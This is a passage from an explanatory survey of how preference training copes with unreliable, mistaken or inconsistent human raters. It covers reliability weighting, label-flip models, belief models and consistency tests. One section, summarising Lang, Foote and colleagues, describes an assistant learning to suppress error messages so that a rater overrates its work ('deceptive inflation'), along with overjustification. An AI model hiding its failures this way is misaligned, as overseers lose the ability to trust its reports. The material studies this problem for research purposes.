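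Singhal and colleagues tested their version in a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable. They report that the resulting preference models gave more weight to factuality than those from existing methods did, which is the direction we would expect from the arithmetic. They present the approach as a complement to other remedies, such as asking raters only easy questions, giving them an AI assistant or relying mainly on AI feedback, and consider it easy to add to existing training methods.

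Of the approaches in this section that developers could use with real raters, this one comes closest to measuring knowledge, because the trust in a label depends on what the rater probably understands. The developer has to estimate that understanding, and a wrong estimate can do harm. If a developer assumes that ordinary users can't judge medical advice, the system will discount a patient's informed preference for a treatment with fewer side effects. The developer also has to assume that the raters would want accuracy, which is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann consider unavoidable.

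### Weighting comparisons by agreement

Other methods estimate from the data how far to trust each comparison. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) introduces reliability-guided preference optimisation (RGPO), which starts with the same kind of expectation-maximisation as Dawid and Skene's. It estimates how often each annotator answers "A", "B" or "tie" when the right answer is each of these. An annotator's reliability score is the average of their chances of being correct in the three cases.

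RGPO then weights each comparison by how strongly the annotators agree, giving reliable annotators more influence. It leaves out the ties and calculates the entropy of the remaining votes, a measure of disagreement that is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. Subtracting the entropy from 1 gives a consistency value, s, and the weight of the comparison in training is

(1 + tanh(s)) / 2

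where tanh is a function that rises from 0 at s = 0 to 0.76 at s = 1. With five equally reliable annotators, a vote of 5 to 0 has a weight of 0.88, a vote of 4 to 1 has 0.64, and a vote of 3 to 2 has 0.51. Even the most divided comparison keeps more than half the weight of a unanimous one.

Huang and colleagues added RGPO to three training methods, using two small language models and two datasets. An AI judge compared the trained models' answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. The length-adjusted win rate rose in all 12 cases, by 0.1 to 11.7 percentage points. On a second test with harder questions, it rose in 10 of the 12. The largest gains came where the original method had failed badly. SimPO, a simplified relative of DPO, had made one model worse than it was before training, and adding RGPO reversed that.

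Most of the benefit came from scoring annotators. With DPO and Llama 3 8B on MultiPref, the length-adjusted win rates were as follows:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO with ordinary voting | 35.6% |
| Weighting comparisons by agreement, without estimating the right answers from annotators' reliability | 35.8% |
| Estimating the right answers from annotators' reliability, without weighting comparisons | 37.5% |
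| Both | 38.3% |

Varying trust from one comparison to the next thus added 0.2 points on its own and 0.8 points on top of the annotator scores. The scoring step also changed which comparisons were used, because training left out ties and the step classed 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, up from 12% under ordinary voting.

RGPO measures how much annotators disagree, not what they know. It describes each annotator the same way for every comparison, so it can't represent someone who judges chemistry well and law badly. If five annotators all believe that tidy code is safe, their unanimous vote for tidy but flawed code gets the highest possible weight. If they understand two tones perfectly but split 3 to 2 over which they like, the comparison gets almost the lowest weight, although nobody has made a mistake.

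Huang and colleagues also tried filtering labels by the annotators' own confidence, which MultiPref records. Dropping the least confident labels raised the length-adjusted win rate from 35.6% to 36.1%. Confidence may be a somewhat better guide to knowledge than agreement, because a rater who knows she is guessing can report it. It would not identify Ines's errors about tidy code, since she feels sure of her choice.

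### Predicting which labels are wrong

Flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO) predicts errors from the answers themselves. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, assume that a rater first chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model and that something then reverses some of the labels. They have in mind distractions and deliberate tampering, rather than errors in the decision itself. The formula is the same as Crowd-BT's, except that the chance of a reversal, ε, depends on the comparison instead of the rater. FA-DPO estimates ε from three kinds of feature:

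- The length of the answers. Longer answers take more effort to judge.
- Their perplexity, which measures how unexpected the text is to a language model. People often find such text harder to understand.
- The reward margin, which is how far apart the model in training places the two answers.

The estimate then controls how strongly each label affects training. Suppose the model currently gives the recorded winner a 50% chance of being better. Ordinary DPO pulls the model towards the label with a force of 0.50. FA-DPO reduces this to 0.30 if ε is 0.2 and to zero if ε is 0.5. If ε is 0.8, the force is −0.30, which pushes the model towards the other answer. FA-DPO can therefore reverse a label's effect, whereas RE-PO could only weaken the effect of a label from a rater it considered better than chance.

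To test the method, Xu and colleagues reversed up to 40% of the labels in two datasets, choosing which to reverse by a formula based on the same kinds of feature. The table shows how often a small language model, Pythia 1B, then scored the originally preferred answer higher on unaltered test pairs.

| Dataset | Method | No labels reversed | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
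| UltraFeedback | FA-DPO | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |
| HH Golden | DPO | 98.9% | 83.5% | 58.6% |
| HH Golden | FA-DPO | 99.6% | 98.1% | 98.8% |

These results are impressive, but the test favors the method. Xu and colleagues let FA-DPO use only length in these runs, to make its task harder. Its predicted reversal rates still correlated at 0.94 with the true ones, so length must have accounted for most of the reversals. Real errors may not follow length so closely. When nobody had reversed any labels, FA-DPO improved accuracy on UltraFeedback by almost five points, but its written answers won no more often than DPO's (66.9% against 67.0%). UltraFeedback's labels also come from an AI, so even that result is not direct evidence of what human raters know.

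In FA-DPO, length and perplexity are rough signs that a comparison is difficult, and the margin reflects how much higher the model in training scores one response than the other. None of these measures a rater's knowledge or the disagreement between raters. The method also doesn't use the rater's identity, so it estimates the same chance of error for a novice and an expert who judge the same pair.

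The method also can't represent a bias towards one kind of answer. Its features, such as the average length of the two answers and the size of the difference between them, describe the pair as a whole and stay the same if the answers swap places. The method can therefore learn that labels on long answers are often wrong, but not that raters favour the longer answer, which would make their labels wrong when the longer answer is worse and right when it is better.

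The method has two mathematical guarantees, but each assumes what the other is meant to provide. Training on partly reversed labels leads to the same preferences as training on clean ones if the estimated reversal rates are correct, and those estimates approach the true rates if the model's preferences are correct. Without correct rates or correct preferences, the data fit two opposite explanations. If a label appears 74% of the time, the true preference for it could equally be 90% with 20% of labels reversed or 10% with 80% reversed.

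FA-DPO fits the reversal rates using what the language model learns early in training, then alternates between improving the model and improving the rates. Xu and colleagues rely on the observation that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. This helps with scattered errors, but a misconception that most raters share is itself a general pattern. The model will probably learn the misconception first and then treat the correct labels as errors, as RE-PO can.

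### Raters who are confidently wrong

In the standard formula, a low β can describe a rater who guesses. But even if β varies between questions, no value of zero or above can describe a rater who reliably picks the worse output because of a mistaken belief. Such raters matter in practice. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors when people check the work of AI models more capable than themselves.

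Suppose Ines picks the tidy, flawed code 20 times in a row, and a developer estimates both her β on code and the rewards from the data. Those 20 choices have a probability of about one in a million if β is zero, but close to one if β is high and she values tidy code more. The fitted model will therefore represent her as an expert on code who wants the flawed version. Letting β depend on the question has made matters worse, because her choices now get the most weight on the subject where she is most mistaken.

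The result is different if other evidence, such as a security test and the assumption that she wants safe code, establishes that the safe code has the higher reward. The best available β is then zero, and the system ignores her choices on code. That prevents the harm, but the model still predicts that she will pick the safe code half the time, when she never does. It also gives no reason to show her the flaw instead of asking someone else.

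Allowing β to be negative seems to solve the problem. For the long technical answers, where raters picked the accurate answer 30% of the time, a β of −0.39 fits their choices exactly and leaves the estimated value of accuracy at 2.20. Daniels-Koch and Freedman's formula allows negative values, although their simulated teachers all have positive ones. Hosseini and colleagues' negative trust works similarly, but applies to everything a rater judges.

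Ines's belief that tidy code is safe still leads her to the right answer whenever the tidy version has no flaw. If it has a flaw in 30% of comparisons, she is right 70% of the time, and a single β for code would be positive. An accurate β would have to be positive when the tidy code is sound and negative when it is flawed, so the developer would need to know which code is flawed before interpreting her choice. She follows the same simple rule in both cases, so a model that included her belief about tidy code could predict all her choices without changing β.

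## Modelling what the rater believes

A belief model describes what the rater thinks an output is or does, as distinct from what it really is or does. It keeps the assumption that people choose sensibly, but only in the light of their own beliefs. In the formula, the rewards that the rater expects replace the rewards that the outputs really have:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(b(A) − b(B))))

Here b(A) is the average of the rewards A might have, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. Suppose safe code is worth 10 more to Ines than unsafe code, and she thinks tidy code has a 98% chance of being safe and clumsy code a 60% chance. Then b is 3.8 higher for the tidy code, so with β at 1 she picks it 98% of the time. One value of β now fits all her choices, whether or not the tidy code has a flaw.

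Beliefs affect what real raters choose. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare 15 pairs of clips of a self-driving car. All the clips showed legal driving, but in each pair one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. Beforehand, some participants watched the car drive well and others watched it crash. Those who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more (p = 0.015). Participants were randomly assigned to the two videos, so a difference in values is an unlikely explanation.

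The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third group that saw no video. The analysis also kept only 46 people per group, out of 259 recruited, and only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. It is therefore hard to say how much such beliefs matter among ordinary raters.

### Telling ignorance from temptation

Evans and colleagues included both false beliefs and time inconsistency in one model so that they could compare them as explanations of the same behaviour. In their simulation, a person walks to lunch on a small map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain, and an observer sees only the route.

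Alice takes the shortest path towards the cafe but stops to eat at a donut shop on the way. She could have gone to the shop's other branch, which was nearer, if she had wanted a donut from the start, and she would have walked on if she had wanted the cafe throughout. Beth has similar preferences but takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the donut shop.

Both discount delayed rewards by dividing them by 1 + k × delay, where k sets how impatient they are. Each meal has one value on arrival and another a step later, so a meal can be pleasant at first and regretted afterwards. For example, suppose k is 1, a donut is worth 10 on arrival and −8 a step later, and the cafe's meal is worth nothing on arrival and 14 a step later.

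| Option | Value without discounting | Value as seen from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Donut shop on the way, 3 steps | 2 | 0.9 |
| Nearer donut shop, 2 steps | 2 | 1.3 |
| Cafe by the direct route, 5 steps | 14 | 2.0 |
| Cafe by the detour, 7 steps | 14 | 1.6 |

Alice is a naive planner, who assumes that her later self will weigh the options as she does now. The direct route to the cafe looks best, so she takes it. At the donut shop's door, the donut is worth 6 to her and the cafe, now two steps away, only 3.5, so she goes in. Beth is a sophisticated planner, who foresees that the direct route would end in a donut. That donut is worth 0.9 to her now, so the detour is her best option.

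Evans and colleagues infer a person's preferences, beliefs and biases from their route by considering a large set of possible people. Each possible person has a value for each restaurant, beliefs about which are open, a level of impatience, a way of planning and an amount of random noise. A program calculates how likely each one would be to take that route and multiplies this by how plausible such a person was before the route was observed. Rescaling the results gives a probability for every combination.

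Alice's route implies either that she chooses very noisily or that she is a naive planner. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than a donut, but not by enough to have resisted the donut.

If the noodle shop is closed and Beth may not know it, she may have set out for noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the cafe. This explanation requires both that she thought the shop was open and that she likes noodles a lot. If she knew it was closed, her route gives no evidence about whether she likes noodles.

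In a third example, the same person eats lunch at the donut chain twice and at the cafe once, taking Beth's detour on the day she reaches the cafe. The model gives a 0.59 probability that she prefers the cafe, even though she chose donuts more often, because the detour makes sense as a way of avoiding temptation. That probability is only a little better than even, though it rises if we assume beforehand that very noisy choosers are rare. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers donuts and treats the detour as noise.

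### Whether people draw the same conclusions

Evans and colleagues checked these inferences against human judgement in three experiments. In the first, 120 people were told that the walker knew which restaurants were open, and were shown two earlier lunches that suggested a preference for the cafe. They then rated four explanations of either Alice's route or Beth's. The highest-rated explanation was giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding temptation for Beth.

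In the second experiment, people had no such background and wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's. They mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. Some suggested that Alice didn't know about the nearer donut shop, or that Beth had expected the noodle shop to be open. The model also ranked false beliefs and preferences above temptation, because a naive or sophisticated planner would take these routes only if the values of the meals fell within a narrow range.

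Fifty people then saw the three lunches, and 54% concluded that the walker preferred the cafe. This is close to the model's 59%, but with so few people it is also consistent with an even split.

The first two experiments suggest that observers can seldom tell from a route alone whether the walker was ignorant or tempted. People explained the route by temptation when they had been told that the walker knew the facts. The experiments also test only whether the model agrees with human observers, who might make the same mistakes. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard.

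### When the rater sees only part of the work

An AI assistant may do much of its work in the background, where the rater can't see it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study raters who compare outputs after seeing only part of what happened. In their model, the rater forms a belief about what happened and chooses according to the reward she expects.

In the main example, an assistant installs software and the rater reads a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. If the log contains nothing about the installation, the rater doesn't know whether the assistant skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error.

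Suppose, with invented numbers, that skipping the installation is worth 0, a failure with a visible error −5, and a failure with a hidden error −6. A rater who sees an empty log and thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure will value the log at −0.6, far above the −5 of a visible error. Standard training therefore rewards hiding errors, although a hidden failure is the worst outcome. If she put the chance at 90%, she would value the empty log at −5.4, and training would no longer favour hiding errors over showing them.

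Lang and colleagues call this first failure deceptive inflation, because the outputs come to look better than they are. The opposite failure is overjustification, in which training favours displays of good work even when they make the outcome worse for the rater. For example, if a rater is too suspicious of short logs, training may favour long logs that prove the installation succeeded, even though she would rather not read them. Lang and colleagues prove that when each outcome always produces the same view, and standard training settles on behaviour that isn't truly best, that behaviour shows at least one of these failures.

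Lang and colleagues then tested what a system could learn if it knew the rater's beliefs exactly. In four simulated settings where the standard method chose the wrong action, the method that used the beliefs chose the best action in three. They put one of the three down to luck, because in that setting the feedback didn't fully determine the reward. A successful installation left the same log whether or not the assistant had used the hiding command, so the rater judged both cases the same way. Even with a perfect model of the rater's beliefs, the system could learn only an average of the two rewards.

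### Features an output has and features the rater sees in it

People rarely form beliefs about everything an assistant might have done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether code is correct. The true value of an output depends on the features it has, while the rater's feedback depends on the features she believes it has.

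They illustrate this with an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching on video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. If we knew what the raters believed, we could treat their approval as approval of grasping, and train the robot to grasp.

In symbols, let λ(x) list how strongly each feature is present in output x, let ε(x) list how strongly the rater believes each one is present, and let R list the reward for each feature. Then

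true value of x = λ(x) · R

feedback on x = ε(x) · R

where the dot means multiplying each feature's strength by its reward and adding up the results. The standard method in effect assumes that ε and λ are the same.

Suppose a rater thinks that tidy code is correct and messy code is not. She gives a tidy but wrong program a score of 3 and a messy but correct one a score of 0. Later she sees a messy program pass its tests and gives it a 2.

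| Program | Features it has | Features she believes it has | Her score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy but wrong | Tidy | Correct and tidy | 3 | 1 |
| Messy but correct | Correct | Neither | 0 | 2 |
| Messy, shown passing its tests | Correct | Correct | 2 | 2 |

The first two scores show only that correctness and tidiness are worth 3 together. Either could account for all 3. The third score shows that correctness is worth 2, so tidiness is worth 1. By her own preferences, the messy but correct program is worth 2 and the tidy but wrong one is worth 1, which reverses the order of her original scores. The belief model uses her mistaken score as evidence of what she wants, whereas a reliability score could only have given us a reason to ignore her.

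Lang and Forré call what the feedback leaves open the ambiguity. With only the first two scores, we could add any number to the reward for correctness and subtract it from the reward for tidiness without changing either score, but the true values would change. They write the ambiguity as

Λ(ker(E) ∩ V)

E turns feature rewards into feedback, and Λ turns them into true values. V is the set of rewards we consider possible, and ker(E) is the set of changes to the rewards that leave all the feedback unchanged. A belief model is complete if the ambiguity contains only zero, so that the feedback determines every true value.

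A model is sure to be complete if we can build the true features of every possible output by adding and subtracting the believed features of outputs the rater has judged. Here, "tidy" is "correct and tidy" minus "correct", so the true value of the tidy but wrong program is 3 − 2 = 1. The rater has to recognise each important feature at least some of the time, but she doesn't need to understand every output.

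Lang and Forré give an example similar to Ines's case. An evaluator scores four pieces of code, one of which has a security flaw that she misses. Her scores contain no information about how she values security, so they fit even a reward function that favours flaws. Adding a piece of code in which she does notice a flaw makes the model complete, even though she still misses the flaw in the first. If Ines never notices a flaw in anything she rates, no belief model can be used to infer from her ratings how much she minds flaws.

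Assumptions about what people want can sometimes replace missing feedback. In another of their examples, a child scores stories that differ in four features. Her scores for four suitable stories are enough to find the reward for each feature, but three are enough if we know that she dislikes moral lessons exactly as much as she likes scary scenes.

### Learning the beliefs from the choices

All of this supposes that we know what the rater believes. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, show that choices can sometimes reveal beliefs and rewards together. Their raters compare short clips of a robot's movement and understand what each clip shows, but may be wrong about what would happen next. The score of a clip is

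the sum of the rewards in the clip + V(final position)

where V is the future reward that the rater expects from the robot's final position. (It is unrelated to the V of Lang and Forré.) Suppose she wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly. She may prefer a clip in which it moves away from the treasure, because she wrongly believes that it can leave by the left edge of the map and reappear on the right. A method that assumes her beliefs are correct may conclude that she likes the left edge for its own sake. This model can attribute her choice to V instead. The two parts are separable because rewards add up over the whole clip, while V depends only on where it ends.

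Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One believed the robot could pass through the walls and come out on the other side. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons from each person to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. No ordinary user would make that many, and the grid is far simpler than a chatbot's answers. Learning was faster when both clips in a comparison ended in the same place, because the future the person expects is then the same for both and cancels out.

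The simulated people also chose exactly as the model assumes. Ines makes a different kind of mistake, since she misjudges the code in front of her. We could treat a break-in at her shop as part of the future she fails to foresee, but we would need clips that show a break-in to learn how much she minds them.

### Raters who are still learning

Beliefs can also change while the system is collecting data. A film viewer may try several genres before discovering that she likes thrillers best. Her choices look inconsistent, but her preferences may have stayed the same while she learned what they were. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* what an observer can infer from such a person. The observer sees only her choices, not the rewards she experiences from them.

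In one version, they assume only that her average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do nearly as well as she does by assuming her latest choice is the best one. But the observer can't learn how much she values the other options. If she watches only thrillers, she may dislike everything else, or she may like all genres equally and have no reason to switch.

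In the other version, she chooses noisily according to her current estimate of each option's reward, and her estimates approach the true rewards. The observer estimates the rewards by counting how often she has picked each option, taking the logarithms and dividing by β. Her early choices distort the result, but they matter less as later ones accumulate.

Suppose a viewer picks thrillers, comedies and documentaries equally often in her first 100 choices, and then settles on 70% thrillers, 20% comedies and 10% documentaries. With β at 1, her settled habits imply that a thriller is worth 1.25 more to her than a comedy. The estimate from all her choices is 1.13 after 1,000 choices and 1.24 after 10,000.

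These results are mathematical, and the study did not test them on people. They also require the learner to find out eventually how good her choices were. If Ines uses flawed code for years without a break-in, her estimate never improves, and the observer would mistake her settled misconception for her true preference. The method also has to assume a value for β.

### Who supplies the belief model

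In most of these studies, the researchers decide what the rater might believe. For a real rater, somebody has to find out. Lang and Forré try to reduce the burden with the idea of covering. One belief model covers another if, for every reward the rater might have, some reward in the covering model produces the same true values and the same feedback. In symbols, for every R there must be an R̂ such that

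Λ̂(R̂) = Λ(R) and Ê(R̂) = E(R)

where the hats mark the covering model. For example, a model with separate features for short lines and clear names could cover a rater who thinks only of tidiness, provided that her idea of tidiness is a weighted sum of the two. A covering model that is also complete recovers the true values, even if we never learn which concepts the rater uses. But a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the rater's own, so it may need more varied feedback.

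They suggest building the covering model from a large AI model, whose internal activity provides the features:

1. Give each output, as the rater saw it, to a version of the AI model that has the rater's blind spots, and record its features.
2. Find the weights on those features that best reproduce the rater's scores.
3. Apply the same weights to the features that the unrestricted AI model finds in the full output.

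The first step is the hardest. If the rater is only missing information, developers can hide the same information from the AI model. If she lacks knowledge, Lang and Forré suggest telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a version from earlier in its training. They say their most precarious assumption is that one of these will work. An earlier version may miss the flaw in tidy code, but it may also make mistakes that Ines wouldn't, and a model that writes like a novice may still represent the flaw internally. The paper proposes experiments but doesn't report any results.

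Economists face a similar difficulty. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys models in which people always choose what is best for them given their beliefs, and their choices look random only because the observer can't see everything that affects them. With suitable assumptions, these models give the same choice formula as models of noisy decision-making. An observer who doesn't know Ines's mood would therefore see noise in her choices about tone even if she never made a mistake.

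### What happens if the belief model is wrong

Results on wrong models of the rater are mixed. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that small errors in a model of human behaviour can, in the worst case, produce arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the reward error is at most proportional to the model error. Similarly, Lang and colleagues prove that if the feedback leaves no ambiguity, a small enough error in the model of the rater's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values, although how small depends on the setting.

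Larger errors can reverse the conclusion. In the hidden-error example, the rater valued an empty log at −0.6 because she gave hidden failure a 10% chance. A developer who knows this, and knows that skipping the installation is worth 0, can divide −0.6 by 0.1 and recover the true value of a hidden failure, −6. If the developer thinks she gave hidden failure a 20% chance, the same division gives −3. Hiding an error then seems better than showing it, which is worth −5.

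The standard method has no model of raters' beliefs and so assumes that those beliefs are correct. *Human irrationality* (2021), a study of simulated people with various biases, compared modelling each bias correctly with always assuming random noise. It reports that using the wrong model did far more damage than the biases themselves. In one case, a short-sighted person went to a nearby reward because she couldn't see a better one further away. Under the standard model, her choice implied that the further reward wasn't much better.

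A wrong belief model can also make a real preference look like a mistake. The rater in the earlier example gave the tidy but wrong program a 3. If we know from her other scores that correctness is worth 2 to her, and she believed the program was correct with probability p, then tidiness must be worth 3 − 2p to her.

| How likely she thought it was that the tidy program was correct | Value of the tidy but wrong program | Value of the messy but correct program |
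|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 0% | 3 | 2 |

Her original order is a mistake only if she thought the tidy program was more likely than not to be correct. If she knew it was wrong and liked it anyway, perhaps as an example of good layout, a developer who assumes she was fooled will give her the program she likes less. Her score of 3 is the same in every row, so we need separate evidence of what she believed, such as whether the score falls when she sees the tidy program fail its tests.

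Belief models also help little when the rater understands both outputs. Ines has no false belief about tone for a model to account for. The model of Evans and colleagues gives each person fixed values for the restaurants, so it could explain her changing picks only as impatience or noise, not as a preference that changes with her mood.

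## Tests that tell missing knowledge from unstable preferences

Developers who use a belief model need evidence of what the rater believed when she chose, and they can gather some of it by asking her again in a different way. The table shows the expected results of seven tests in four situations. Ines is an example of three of these situations because she guesses about password storage, has a misconception about tidy code and changes her mind about tone.

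| Test | Guessing for lack of knowledge | Misconception | Changing preference | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question later | Answer often changes | Same answer | Answer often changes | Answer often changes |
| Reword it | Answer often changes | Same answer, unless the new words affect the belief | May change if the words bring something else to mind | Answer often changes |
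| Swap the order of the outputs | Answer often changes | Same answer | Same answer, if her mood is the same | Answer often changes |
| Offer "I cannot tell" and "equally good" | "I cannot tell" | Neither | Usually neither | "Equally good" |
| Ask questions with known answers | About half right | Wrong wherever the misconception misleads her | Right, if she knows the subject | Right, if she knows the subject |
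| Ask how confident she is | Low | High | Can be high each time | Low |
| Supply the missing fact and ask again | Settles on one answer | Switches | Keeps changing | Still has no preference |

The first three tests detect instability but can't show its source, and all three miss a misconception.

### Asking the same question again

Even experts often change their answers to questions of fact rather than preference, such as whether a patient has cancer. In *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022) reanalysed two sets of repeated diagnoses in which follow-up research had established the correct diagnoses. In one, 102 radiologists judged up to 109 mammograms twice, three to nine months apart, and typically changed 21% of their diagnoses. In the other, 13 physicians judged 300 images of the lower spine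 twice, three months apart, and typically changed 13%. Ambiguous images are a more likely cause of most of these changes than any slight day-to-day variation in a doctor's willingness to risk a false alarm.

Litvinova and colleagues use a simple model to explain when doctors change their diagnoses. In the model, a doctor notices a few cues in an image and chooses the diagnosis that most of them support. Suppose she notices five cues, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the right diagnosis. She will be right 68% of the time and contradict herself on 43% of repeats. If the image is misleading and each cue has only a 10% chance of being right, she will be wrong 99% of the time but contradict herself on less than 2% of repeats. The real doctors showed the same pattern. They changed their diagnoses most often on images that divided their colleagues, and less often where most doctors agreed,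 even if the majority was wrong. The evidence from images that misled the majority is weaker in the spine data, which contain few such images.

A repeat also has to come late enough that the rater doesn't answer from memory. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 15 to 20 items per rater, each after at least 20 other items and preferably in a separate session. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

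Repeating a question under the same working conditions can miss a sustained change in a rater's emotions, attention or self-control while annotating, which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* calls a "rater state shift". Suppose raters choose the more comforting of two answers 50% of the time when rested and 70% when under strain, and strained raters supply 80% of the labels. The pooled rate will be 66%, however many labels the developers collect. Asking strained raters again during the same shift would produce much the same answers, but asking them when rested could expose the difference. This effect remains a hypothesis, and most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content rather than people who compare answers.

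### An index of expertise

*Empirical assessment of expertise* introduced the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, which measures expertise without an answer key. The index divides discrimination (how much a rater's scores differ between items) by inconsistency (how much they differ when the rater scores the same item again). The table applies it to three raters who each score four pieces of code twice, out of 100.

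| Rater | Tidy, flawed | Tidy, safe | Clumsy, flawed | Clumsy, safe | Discrimination | Inconsistency | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 78, 82 | 82, 78 | 38, 42 | 42, 38 | 1,067 | 8 | 133 |
| Security engineer | 15, 25 | 95, 85 | 5, 15 | 85, 75 | 3,333 | 50 | 67 |
| Someone guessing | 30, 70 | 60, 40 | 45, 75 | 65, 35 | 50 | 475 | 0.1 |

Discrimination is the variance of a rater's four average scores, multiplied by two because each average combines two scores. Inconsistency is the average variance between the two scores for the same piece of code. The guesser scores low on the index, but Ines scores twice as high as the engineer because Ines's scores hardly change when she rates the same code again.

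A better choice of items can expose Ines's reliance on tidiness. If the test used only the two tidy pieces of code, she would give both an average score of 80, and her index would fall to zero, while the engineer's would be 98. But the developer would know to hold tidiness constant only if they already suspected that Ines relied on it.

Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins (2009), in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, found a similar problem with real people. Qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rated the risk in flying scenarios involving weather. The three groups did not differ significantly on the index. The qualified pilots discriminated most between the scenarios, but the geography students were the most consistent. In a second study, Pauley and colleagues tested only qualified pilots and added a task that made earlier answers harder to remember,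 and the index was related to flight experience. Memory may therefore have inflated some scores in the first study, although testing only qualified pilots may also explain the different result.

### Changing the order or the wording

Swapping the order of two answers detects raters who choose by position. Suppose a rater without a preference always clicks on the left-hand answer. If she sees the same pair again in the same order, she will choose the same answer and seem to have a firm preference, but if the order is swapped, she will choose the other one. A rater who clicks at random will contradict herself about half the time in either case.

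People may not know that position affects their choices. Wu describes an older experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but none mentioned position as a reason. Ines would pass a test for this effect on code, because she picks the tidy version wherever it appears.

Rewording a question tests whether a rater's judgement depends on the phrasing. The two versions must mean the same thing. "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" do not, because the second adds a criterion. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "hack a computer" and "gain unauthorized access to a computer system" as a valid pair. Even this pair may partly test vocabulary, since a rater has to know that the two phrases are equivalent.

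### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

The case for such tests comes largely from research on surveys. Ghafouri and colleagues cite Converse (1964), who found that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many of these answers seemed to be non-attitudes, meaning that people had no real opinion and answered out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant.

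Other research concerns constructed preferences. People may choose one option over another but score the second higher when they rate each separately. They also respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, which mean the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues consider such preferences a weak signal of what people value. If an annotator chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, they think it can be reasonable to train on that as a weak preference for A. They object to treating such a preference like a non-attitude, or like an effect of wording that the model shouldn't learn.

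Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in two datasets. One was PRISM, the set of scored chatbot answers that Raj also used. The other was *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which contains 15,000 ratings in which 100 annotators judged how harmful 150 requests were. Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find items with similar meanings that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

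| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Typical annotator's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (20%) | 56% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (36%) | 37% |

The rate of inconsistency in PRISM evidently depends on which pairs one counts, which is why the two rates look incompatible. The higher rate is close to the 55% found in an appendix check, which used a much larger pool of 43,933 similar pairs.

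The PluriHarms figure overstates annotators' inconsistency, because similar requests can differ in how harmful they are. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of requests, and the researchers judged that in four of those pairs the two requests deserved different scores. For example, they expected annotators to be more worried by a request for students' personal details than by one about how a school records grades. By the appendix's classification, 106 of the 240 supposed inconsistencies are cases where annotators scored the more harmful request over 15 points higher, as the researchers expected of a careful rater.

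A stricter analysis found 78 strong inconsistencies, or 11.6% of the 673. In 47 of them, an annotator's scores for two equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points. In the other 31, an annotator scored the less harmful request more than 15 points higher than the more harmful one. The researchers also asked 15 new participants to score reworded items. Two of them (about 13%) gave scores at least 15 points apart to requests with the same meaning.

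In PRISM, 44 of the 136 inconsistent pairs were exact repeats, in which the same person had scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers read each case and sorted them as follows:

| Label | Cases | Typical grounds for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | Nothing in the exchange to have a preference about, as with a greeting |
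| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | More than one reasonable way to judge the answer |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | Signs of confusion or inattention, such as a 47 for an answer that only repeated the prompt |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Moderate scores on a question of values |

The researchers classified only inconsistent cases, so these percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are. They acknowledge this and say that others might classify borderline cases differently.

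### The missing category

None of the four labels fits a rater who has a preference but doesn't know enough to apply it. Someone may firmly want accurate answers but be unable to tell whether a particular answer is accurate.

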